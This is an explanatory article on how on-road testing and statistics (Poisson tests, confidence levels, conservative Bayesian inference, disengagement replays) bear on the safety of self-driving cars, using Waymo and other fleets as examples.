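# What on-road testing shows about the safety of self-driving cars

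## What on-road testing is and what it is asked to show

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to watch the road, choose a path, steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS, when together they can do the whole driving task within stated conditions without needing a human driver. On-road testing means running such a system on public streets, in ordinary traffic, to learn how it behaves.

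Companies that run self-driving cars announce how many million miles their fleets have driven and how few crashes they have had, and invite the public to conclude that the cars drive more safely than people do. Whether that follows depends on whether a person or the software was driving, which roads the cars used, and what the companies counted.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

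Driving automation is usually described using J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, which grades it from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (able to drive wherever a human could). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human in the driver's seat must stay attentive and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners use in their own cars, is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt the human to take over. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a Level 4 vehicle as entirely responsible for the driving within a specified set of conditions, with no human driver required.

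An automation level describes how driving tasks are divided between the system and a person, not how well the system drives. The level still affects what test miles can show. In a Level 2 car, a person may have corrected the software during a crash-free mile, so even a very large number of such miles does not show how well the software would drive alone.

A Level 4 system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which its developer intends it to drive itself. An ODD can be as narrow as a few square miles of dry, well-mapped streets, and it can change suddenly. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, from every freeway in the state. Waymo kept its service on city streets and said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the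 wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Any safety figure therefore applies only to the ODD in which it was measured. The crash comparisons on Waymo's Safety Impact web page cover surface streets but not freeways, because the company has too few freeway miles to compare. None of the cities covered gets much snow. Good results in these comparisons don't show how safely the cars would drive on a freeway in a blizzard.

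### Supervised miles, driverless miles and mixed traffic

In supervised operation, the ADS drives while a trained person sits at the wheel, ready to take over. In driverless operation, there is no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only", which is a little misleading because many of them have no rider either. Teoh and colleagues avoid the term for that reason. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's utilities regulator to show that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. People can still be involved in driverless operation, since a Waymo car that meets a confusing scene can contact a remote agent, who supplies information to help it interpret its surroundings.

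A good supervisor prevents some of the crashes that a test would otherwise have revealed. *Driving to Safety*, an influential study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes how engineers try to recover this information by reviewing an incident to estimate what the car would have done had nobody intervened, and whether a crash would have followed. In driverless operation, no such estimate is needed because the actual outcome is on record.

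Public mileage totals often don't clearly separate supervised from unsupervised driving. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

All of this driving takes place in mixed traffic, because the purpose of on-road testing is to expose the car to human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose behaviour the tester does not control. Kalra and Paddock contrast a self-driving car with a curtain air bag, which engineers can test well enough in a laboratory because the part is simple and they can recreate the conditions in which it will operate. They cannot fully recreate traffic, because nobody can list in advance everything that people do at a busy junction.

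The on-road record mixes the automated system's behavior with that of other road users. In one case, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then a Level 4 developer, and the Cruise car dragged her. A human driver began that crash and the automated car probably made it worse. More often, another driver rear-ends an automated car that has stopped at a light. Waymo counts collisions regardless of fault, so it doesn't have to settle who was to blame in each one. Its count also includes crashes that an automated car provokes by braking for no good reason, which a tally of at-fault crashes would miss when the other driver is formally to blame.

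### From test fleet to taxi service

Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, almost always with trained operators at the wheel. It had 55 vehicles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. According to Kothari, Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million autonomous miles had taken ten years and the next 10 million had taken about one year.

Driverless mileage started later and grew faster. Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, and its total passed one million in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Teoh and colleagues' figures for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles add up to about 39 million miles for 2024. Waymo's total was more than 220 million at the end of March 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026), and 271.3 million at the end of June, an increase of about 50 million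 in three months. Of that total, 92 million miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

In late October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Waymo's total above 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (2026). "Autonomous" can include supervised miles. The claim is probably true even if it counts only driverless miles, which would have passed 300 million by about the end of August at the spring's pace. The June figure is still better for calculations because it is explicitly driverless and broken down by city.

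Google drove its 1.3 million miles in a test programme. Most of Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from a commercial ride-hailing service, including the empty trips between passengers. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operates in 15 US cities. "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality," it told investors and the press in February 2026 (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

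Testing continues, however, both alongside the paid service and within it. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing to run cars without a specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only for its own employees, and was starting to drive its newest vehicle, a Hyundai, with a specialist present (Waymo 2026). CBS News reports that cars in the paid service have also passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets, and failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The last of these faults led Waymo to recall nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026.

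### Finding faults, judging readiness, measuring safety

Companies use road driving to find faults, to judge whether a system is ready for release, and to measure how safe it has been since. They and their critics tend to cite the same mileage for all three purposes, although each needs different evidence.

To find faults, engineers need incidents recorded in enough detail to show what went wrong. One may be enough, and the number of miles driven before it hardly matters. The California freeway ban is an example. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. They hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in a count of crashes. The DMV still considered it and similar earlier incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond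 to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and another hundred million uneventful miles on city streets would not provide that evidence.

A developer has to predict whether a particular version of the software is safe enough to run without a driver in a particular ODD, because that combination has no driverless record yet. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) describes Waymo's approach to expansion as a series of steps that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. The company sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results and the methods behind them, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Its engineers check each candidate release against acceptance criteria described in Waymo (2026). Road miles are only part of the safety case, since Kalra and Paddock found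 that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

What counts as "unreasonable" is also a judgement, and no amount of driving can settle it. Waymo states that its published crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it makes any claim to be "safe enough" in the safety case, before release.

Measuring safety after release requires a complete count of a defined type of event, the number of miles in which those events occurred, and a comparable figure for human drivers. Completeness matters much more than detail about any single crash, because a missing crash or an inflated mileage total directly distorts the result. That result is an average over past driving. Most of Waymo's comparisons pool all its driverless miles to date, across many software versions, because splitting them up would leave too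 few events in each part.

A fleet can do well by one of these tests and badly by another. In the autumn of 2026, Waymo had far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers did, but it also had a fault in handling freeway construction zones that had come back after the company tried to correct it.

### The basic calculation

Most of the argument over self-driving safety concerns measurement after release, and the arithmetic behind it is short:

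crash rate = number of events ÷ miles driven

rate ratio = crash rate of the system ÷ crash rate of human drivers

The miles driven are the exposure, the amount of driving during which an event could have happened. Because crashes are rare, researchers usually state the rate as incidents per million miles (IPMM).

In an invented example, a driverless fleet covers 10 million miles in a city and is involved in 20 injury crashes, or 2 IPMM. Human drivers in the same city cover 2 billion miles and are involved in 10,000 such crashes, or 5 IPMM. The rate ratio is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, so the fleet's injury crash rate is 60 percent lower. At the human rate, the fleet would have had 50 crashes over its 10 million miles, 30 more than it did. The 68 percent reduction that Teoh and colleagues report for Waymo is the same kind of figure, from a ratio of 0.32.

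Dividing crashes by miles driven helps avoid mistaking an increase in driving for a decline in safety. If the fleet drives 20 million miles the next year and has 36 crashes, the count has nearly doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1.8 crashes per million miles.

Some companies invert the crash rate and report miles per crash, which in this example is 500,000 for the fleet and 200,000 for humans. The information is the same, but comparisons are easier to misread. Waymo uses an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for such studies. One system drives 1 million miles per crash where humans drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where humans drive 250,000. The difference is 250,000 miles in both cases, but the first system has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50 percent fewer.

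The comparison thus rests on two counts of events and two of miles, and the difficulty is in making the fleet's counts comparable with the human drivers'. In the invented city, suppose the fleet had driven only in quiet suburbs, where human drivers have just 2 injury crashes per million miles. The ratio would then be 1, and the 60 percent advantage would disappear even though the cars drove no differently. If the fleet had driven only in a crowded centre where the human rate was 8, the ratio would be 0.25, and the comparison with the city-wide rate would have understated the fleet's advantage.

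Which events are counted matters just as much. Google's self-driving cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles up to 2015, or about 8.5 per million miles. Seven were too minor to require a report to the DMV, and without them the rate drops to about 3.

Kalra and Paddock calculate a national benchmark for human drivers by dividing the 32,719 people killed on US roads in 2013 by the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. The result is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 77 reported injuries over the same distance. Injuries are common enough that a fleet of moderate size soon has enough of them to calculate a useful rate. At the national rate, however, only about three deaths would be expected even in the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had logged by June 2026.

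## How many miles a safety claim needs

A fleet that drove exactly as dangerously as the average American would be involved in an average of three deaths over 271.3 million miles, but it could be involved in one or five without unusual luck. Three expected deaths are therefore too few for a strong test of safety. A safety claim needs enough miles to distinguish how well the cars drive from chance.

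The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a fleet should see m events on average over some distance, the probability that it sees exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If events occur at a constant rate and the expected number, m, is 3, the chance of seeing none is 5 percent, exactly three 22 percent, and five or more 18 percent. The constant rate is a simplification, since Waymo's software and the streets it drives on both change as the miles accumulate, but nearly all the published calculations assume it.

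### A run without a death

Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared Google's 1.3 million test miles with human driving. They found that the self-driving cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but there were too few miles to conclude anything about injuries or deaths. This led Kalra and Paddock to ask in 2016 how many miles would be enough.

The easiest version of the problem assumes that the cars never fail. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile, where a failure can mean a death, an injury or a crash. The reliability R is 1 − F, the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, and the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. The confidence that a clean run of n miles supports is then

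C = 1 − R^n

and solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, R, the probability of driving a mile without a death, is 99.9999989 percent. At 95 percent confidence, n is 275 million miles driven without a death. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because both are much more common than deaths.

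The required distance depends heavily on the choice of 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence when it tests components. That level would cut the distance for deaths to about 64 million miles, while 99 percent would raise it to more than 420 million.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. If a fleet drives n miles with no events, then at 95 percent confidence its true rate is no higher than 3 ÷ n. The rule follows from the Poisson formula, which reduces to P(0) = e^(−m) when k = 0. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives m = ln 20, which is 2.996, or about 3. For 275 million miles without a death, the limit is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate. A company that reports 10 million miles without a death has shown only that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times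 the human average.

The 95 percent means that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would produce a clean run that long only one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the cars are safer than human drivers. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate of how likely that seemed before the test.

Requiring 275 million miles without a death would also fail many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with a death rate 80 percent below the human one should average 0.6 deaths over that distance. It would have a 45 percent chance of at least one death, and so of failing a test meant to show only that it is no worse than human drivers.

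### Measuring a rate, and beating the human one

Real fleets do have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock went on to ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to a given precision. If it has x failures in n miles, the estimated rate is x ÷ n, and for large counts the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √x ÷ n on either side. Relative to the estimate itself, the margin is 1.96 ÷ √x, and it depends only on the number of failures. For a margin δ, the fleet therefore needs

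x = (1.96 ÷ δ)² failures, or n = (1.96 ÷ δ)² ÷ λ miles

where λ is the true rate. Pinning the rate down to within 20 percent takes 96 failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin to 10 percent would quadruple the distance.

Most people want to know whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and answering that takes a significance test. Researchers assume that the cars are no safer than people and reject that assumption only if the cars' record would be surprising if it were true. They may wrongly conclude that the cars are safer, a risk that a 5 percent significance level limits. They may also miss a real improvement, and the test's statistical power is the chance of detecting one. Kalra and Paddock suggest that people may worry less about missing an improvement, but they consider it a serious error too, because it could keep a life-saving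 technology off the road.

With a human rate H and a lower rate λ for the cars, the distance needed for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. If the cars' death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, the test requires 11.3 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 99 deaths and human drivers would have 124. Without the power term, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that is 20 percent safer then has only a 50 percent chance of demonstrating it. With the power term, a 5 percent improvement requires 215 billion miles.

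| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, that the rate is no higher than this, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
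| A rate 20% below the human one, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The years in the table are based on a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph, which Kalra and Paddock thought aggressive when Google had 55 cars. Such a fleet covers about 22 million miles a year. Waymo drove more than twice that in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would cover the 275 million miles, which looked like more than a decade's work in 2016, in less than a year and a half. The 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

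The study's formulas still hold under their stated conditions, and its warning about small improvements still applies. But the fleet it assumes is out of date, and the 20 percent improvement behind its most quoted figure no longer looks like the relevant case.

### When the cars are much safer than people

A large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. Write the cars' rate as (1 − A) × H, where A is the improvement, and the formula for 80 percent power becomes

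n = 6.19 ÷ H × (1 − A) ÷ A²

Raising A, the fractional cut in the death rate, from 0.2 to 0.8 divides the required distance by 64. For an 80 percent cut, the formula gives about 177 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago.

That figure is wrong, because it is less than the 275 million miles that a perfect fleet needs. The formula even gives zero miles for cars that never kill anyone (A = 1).

The formula approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution, which is reasonable only when the counts are large. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation is for cases with more than 30 expected failures, though their charts include improvements of up to 90 percent. In 177 million miles, a fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers expects 0.4 deaths. A fleet no better than human drivers expects 1.9, and has no deaths about 15 percent of the time. Even a record of no deaths would therefore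 miss the 5 percent standard, so the test has no power rather than the supposed 80 percent.

The remedy is to use the Poisson probabilities directly. The tester sets the maximum number of deaths the fleet may have and still pass, then finds the distance at which a fleet no better than human drivers would have that many deaths or fewer only 5 percent of the time. The tester can then calculate how often a fleet with the hoped-for improvement would pass. The results below are for an 80 percent improvement on 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

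| Deaths allowed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed | Chance that a fleet 80% safer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 87% |

A test with at least 80 percent power must allow two deaths and cover about 580 million miles. Its power is 87 percent, because deaths come in whole numbers and a test that allowed only one would fall below 80 percent. The 580 million miles is more than three times what the normal approximation gives, and about a twentieth of the 11 billion miles that people still quote.

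The number of miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars really are, which nobody knows in advance. If they are 90 percent safer, a test of 435 million miles that allows one death is enough. If they are only 50 percent safer, which would still save thousands of lives a year across the country, the test has to allow 12 deaths and cover about 1.8 billion miles.

Safety claims about more common events require far less driving. Waymo estimates that on the streets where it operates, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes and 3.77 crashes with any injury per million miles. Reaching the same 6.3 expected events therefore takes about 30 million miles for serious injuries and fewer than 2 million for injuries of any kind. This is why Waymo can report statistically significant results for injuries in individual cities but says little about deaths.

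### Deaths and vehicles in fatal crashes

The 580 million figure uses the national death rate, which is a poor match for a robotaxi fleet. That rate counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts fatal crashes involving its cars, regardless of who died or which vehicle they were in.

The number of vehicles in fatal crashes is usually higher than the number of deaths, because collisions between vehicles are common. If two cars collide and one driver dies, that counts as one death but two vehicles. The reverse can also happen, as when a car hits a tree and three people in it die. Comparing a fleet's count of vehicles in fatal crashes with the national death rate will therefore tend to make the fleet look worse than it is. Vehicle counts suit the Poisson formula better than death counts, since deaths in the same car are not independent.

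Teoh and colleagues give a human rate in the right unit, involvements in fatal crashes per mile. They count 4,895 involvements of human drivers over about 222 billion miles in the urban areas where Waymo ran without drivers from 2021 to 2024, excluding interstates and freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national death rate. Some of the gap comes from counting involvements instead of deaths and some presumably from the different roads, but the totals don't show how much is due to each.

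At a rate of 2.2 events per 100 million miles, 6.3 expected events take about 285 million miles. This roughly halves the 580 million miles required by the exact test for an 80 percent improvement, with no change in the cars.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human fatality rate as known and warned that this made their mileage estimates too low. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying risk, and that risk changes over time. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock recommended a test that treats both the human and self-driving rates as uncertain, which would require even more miles.

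The chance error in the human rate is small, about 1.4 percent with 4,895 events. Waymo tested the effect of the human sample size by holding its own record fixed at 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varying the number of human miles in the comparison. Beyond 100 million human miles, the confidence intervals barely changed, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the fleet's own small crash count.

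The number of miles needed depends on which human driving the comparison includes. The national rate includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Excluding motorcycles lowers the human rate, so self-driving cars need more miles to show that theirs is lower. Collecting more human data doesn't shrink this difference.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. They list the ratio to the human rate as 0.00, with no confidence interval. This is weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crash involvements over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have had none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles.

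The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. An empty Waymo had stopped for a red light, with another car stopped behind it. The article judges that the crash was not Waymo's fault.

The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car, and he died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo reported to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that its car was going 8 mph.

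In August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into a Dallas street late at night. He fell into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo collided. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* reports Waymo's account that its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear. At least three fatal crashes have now involved a Waymo.

Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles Waymo had logged by the end of June. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had about six involvements over that distance. Waymo's two are a third as many, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent standard.

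The result is also sensitive to the benchmark, which covers 2021 to 2024, leaves out Atlanta and weights each city by human miles instead of Waymo's. If the true human rate on Waymo's streets were 10 percent higher, the chance would fall to 4 percent and the result would count as significant. If it were 10 percent lower, the chance would rise to nearly 10 percent.

Adding the Dallas crash weakens the evidence. It happened outside the five cities in Waymo's mileage total, so a proper count would also need the company's Dallas miles. As a rough guide, an average fleet would be expected to have 6.6 involvements in 300 million miles, and would have three or fewer about 10 percent of the time. With three crashes, Waymo needs about 350 million miles to pass the test at the 5 percent level, and a fourth would raise that to about 415 million.

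Somebody else seems to have started the trouble in all three cases, but excluding them would be fair only if similar cases were also excluded from the human figure. The 4,895 involvements in that figure include many drivers who did nothing wrong, such as people hit while waiting at a light.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't yet driven enough miles in the areas where it operates to detect a statistically significant difference. It includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category. Its stated practice is to publish the benchmark and method first, calculate how many miles a test would need, and run the test once it has driven that many.

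The arithmetic supports Waymo on this. The company uses 95 percent confidence intervals that allow for error in both directions, which is stricter than the one-sided tests above. By that standard, detecting an 80 percent improvement with 80 percent power takes about 328 million miles, even at the higher human rate. Waiting also helps guard against false positives from repeated testing. A company that ran the test every quarter and announced the first significant result would have several chances to get one by luck, and its real error rate would be well above 5 percent.

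### Adding evidence from before the road

All of these calculations treat the road record as the only evidence. Engineers have other evidence before a car goes on the road, such as tests of its parts, simulations, and the performance of earlier designs. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. It represents what someone believes about the unknown failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the road record to produce a new distribution, called the posterior. The posterior gives the probability that the cars are safer than human drivers, which a 95 percent confidence level does not.

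The idea came into software safety through aviation, where regulators wanted flight-critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer may conclude after watching a system run for a time t₀ without failing. Their answer for the probability that it will run for a further time t is

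R(t) = [(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]^a

where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, this reduces to t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), and setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. However long a system has run without failing, such an observer should give only even odds that it will run for as long again.

That means 275 million miles without a death would justify only a 50 percent probability of no deaths in the next 275 million. The probability is high only for distances much shorter than those already driven. After 50 million miles without a death, it is 95 percent for roughly the next 2.6 million.

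Strong prior beliefs change how many miles a safety claim needs, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini take a case where the required median time to failure is a million hours and the tester can run only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the observer must already more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

Strigini returned to the problem with a group that applied it to self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presented the method, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) developed it further, using the RAND figures for comparison.

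They start from the premise that nobody can honestly write down a complete prior. The usual workaround is to pick a standard prior meant to express ignorance, but the number of miles required depends on which one is chosen. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 275 million failure-free miles to support parity with human drivers, the same as RAND's calculation. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, requires about 176 million.

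The group's method, which it calls conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less information. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on any real car's failure rate. Of all the priors that fit those two statements, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

With a clean record, the worst case is simple. There is a probability θ that the car just meets the goal and a probability 1 − θ that it is barely worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean miles, the odds that the claim is true are

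odds = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. If the assessor is initially 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal, the starting odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is initially only 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's 275 million.

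The formula requires fewer miles when the assessor is more confident in the claim before testing. At θ = 50 percent, it requires 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure. At θ = 95 percent, it requires none, because the assessor already believes the claim. Driving 69 million miles without a fatality is weak evidence in itself, because a car no better than human drivers would have a 47 percent chance of doing so.

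### What the prior has to carry

Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90 percent confidence could come from relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that can bring the car to a safe stop, built without machine learning so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Verification results, simulated driving and the record of similar systems would add to that confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same reasoning to safety cases and finds that the method can reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence is already high.

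The most natural source of confidence in a new system is the developer's track record, but a track record is hard to build. If a developer has used the same process on several systems and every one met its target, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of past successes. Reaching 90 percent takes eight successes. Each of those eight systems would have to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and showing that for even one of them from road driving alone would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

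They also doubted that combining several moderate sources of evidence helps very much. A good process followed by a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they didn't think the gain was dramatic. The later work doesn't overturn this. An assessor can use it to work out how much a given prior helps, but the developer still has to justify the prior.

Because the prior is so optimistic, a single death weakens it greatly. For a claimed rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a record with one death needs 3.9 billion miles under the 90 percent prior, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Applying their theorem to the claim that the cars only match human drivers gives about 1.6 billion miles with one death, compared with 69 million with none.

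Most of that jump comes from the floor, which they set at one death per million billion miles. The worst-case prior assumes that a good car has the lowest death rate the floor allows. A death is then almost impossible for a good car, so one death is strong evidence of a bad one. If the floor is raised a thousandfold, the 1.6 billion miles needed falls to about 920 million. No road test could distinguish the two floors, yet the choice between them changes the required mileage by more than twice Waymo's total driverless mileage to June 2026. This seems to me the weakest part of the method, at least for records that include a death.

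Waymo's record also shows that a safety goal must specify which crashes count. Its cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet a hundred times safer than human drivers, measured by involvement in fatal crashes, would have two or more in that distance only about once in 600 tries. But a hundredfold reduction in involvement was probably never achievable on roads full of human drivers, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it, so the record doesn't show that Waymo's software is bad. A hundredfold reduction might be achievable if the goal covered only the crashes a car could have prevented, but then the road record and the human benchmark would both have to count only those.

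A prior can also be wrong, so the practical response is to limit the harm while testing it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes an argument by Bishop and colleagues that some "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable. In this process, the developer starts with a small deployment, where a mistaken belief can hurt few people, and uses each safe stretch to justify a somewhat larger one. Conservative inference gives a lower bound on the chance that the next stretch will have no failures, and the bound rises as the cars drive more miles without one.

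In the newest work on the method, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that watches a self-driving car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor has to guess which kind of failure occurred, and the natural precaution is to make pessimistic assumptions. Salako and Muhammad prove that these assumptions can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, because an assumption that is cautious in one calculation need not be cautious in another.

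## Supervised test miles and disengagements

A test driver watches the car and either lets it carry on or takes control. The driver can make a mistake by taking over needlessly or by missing a real danger. Until the early 2020s, self-driving cars drove nearly all their miles with a test driver aboard, so what those miles show about the software depends on what happened at each takeover.

### From takeover to replay

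Engineers call a switch from automated to human control a disengagement. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how this worked in Uber's test cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian. Drivers could end automated driving by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. The system could also hand control back. If the car was about to leave the streets Uber had mapped, the system sounded a warning in advance, and if the driver did nothing, it sounded another and began to slow the car. If a sensor or the data recording failed, the only warning came at the moment of the handover.

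After a driver took over, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds. The driver was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if the car had merely behaved oddly, then report the event to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. The driver therefore had to choose the first label quickly, while also driving.

The car's own log is much more detailed, and a developer can use it to estimate whether a crash would have followed if nobody had intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this. Engineers start with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software, and let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds. They use the software version that was running that day, because Waymo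 had already used lessons from the same events to improve later versions.

The engineers then check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user did in the recording. An overlap does not always mean a crash. Suppose the car starts to brake for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the test driver, who can see that she isn't going to cross, takes over and drives on. In the replay the car keeps braking, and the vehicle behind, following its recorded path, runs into it. The real driver behind had no reason to brake, but would have had one if the car ahead had kept braking. So when there is an overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded path with one generated by a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions. If the two still touch, they estimate how badly someone might be hurt from the speed and angle of the impact and what the car hit.

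In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix and made contact with something 19 times, including once when a pedestrian walked into a stationary car. Simulated replays of test drivers' takeovers found 27 more cases in which the software would have had a collision. Counting these raises the rate from 3.1 to 7.5 contacts per million miles, which implies that the drivers prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. The study also covers 65,000 driverless miles, with one collision. Across all its miles, eight events were serious enough to set off an airbag in some vehicle, and five of those reached that severity only in simulation.

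These figures depend on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In one replay, a car comes the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The Waymo brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired and would not react. That is plausible, but a more alert driver might have avoided the crash. Waymo's model can also miss crashes, because it gives a single response to each situation and so leaves out the chance that the driver behind was looking at a phone.

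Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of disengagements. The 27 that did end in simulated contact were therefore less than a thousandth of the total, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. If the model wrongly predicted no contact in even one of every thousand, the true number of prevented contacts would be about double the published one.

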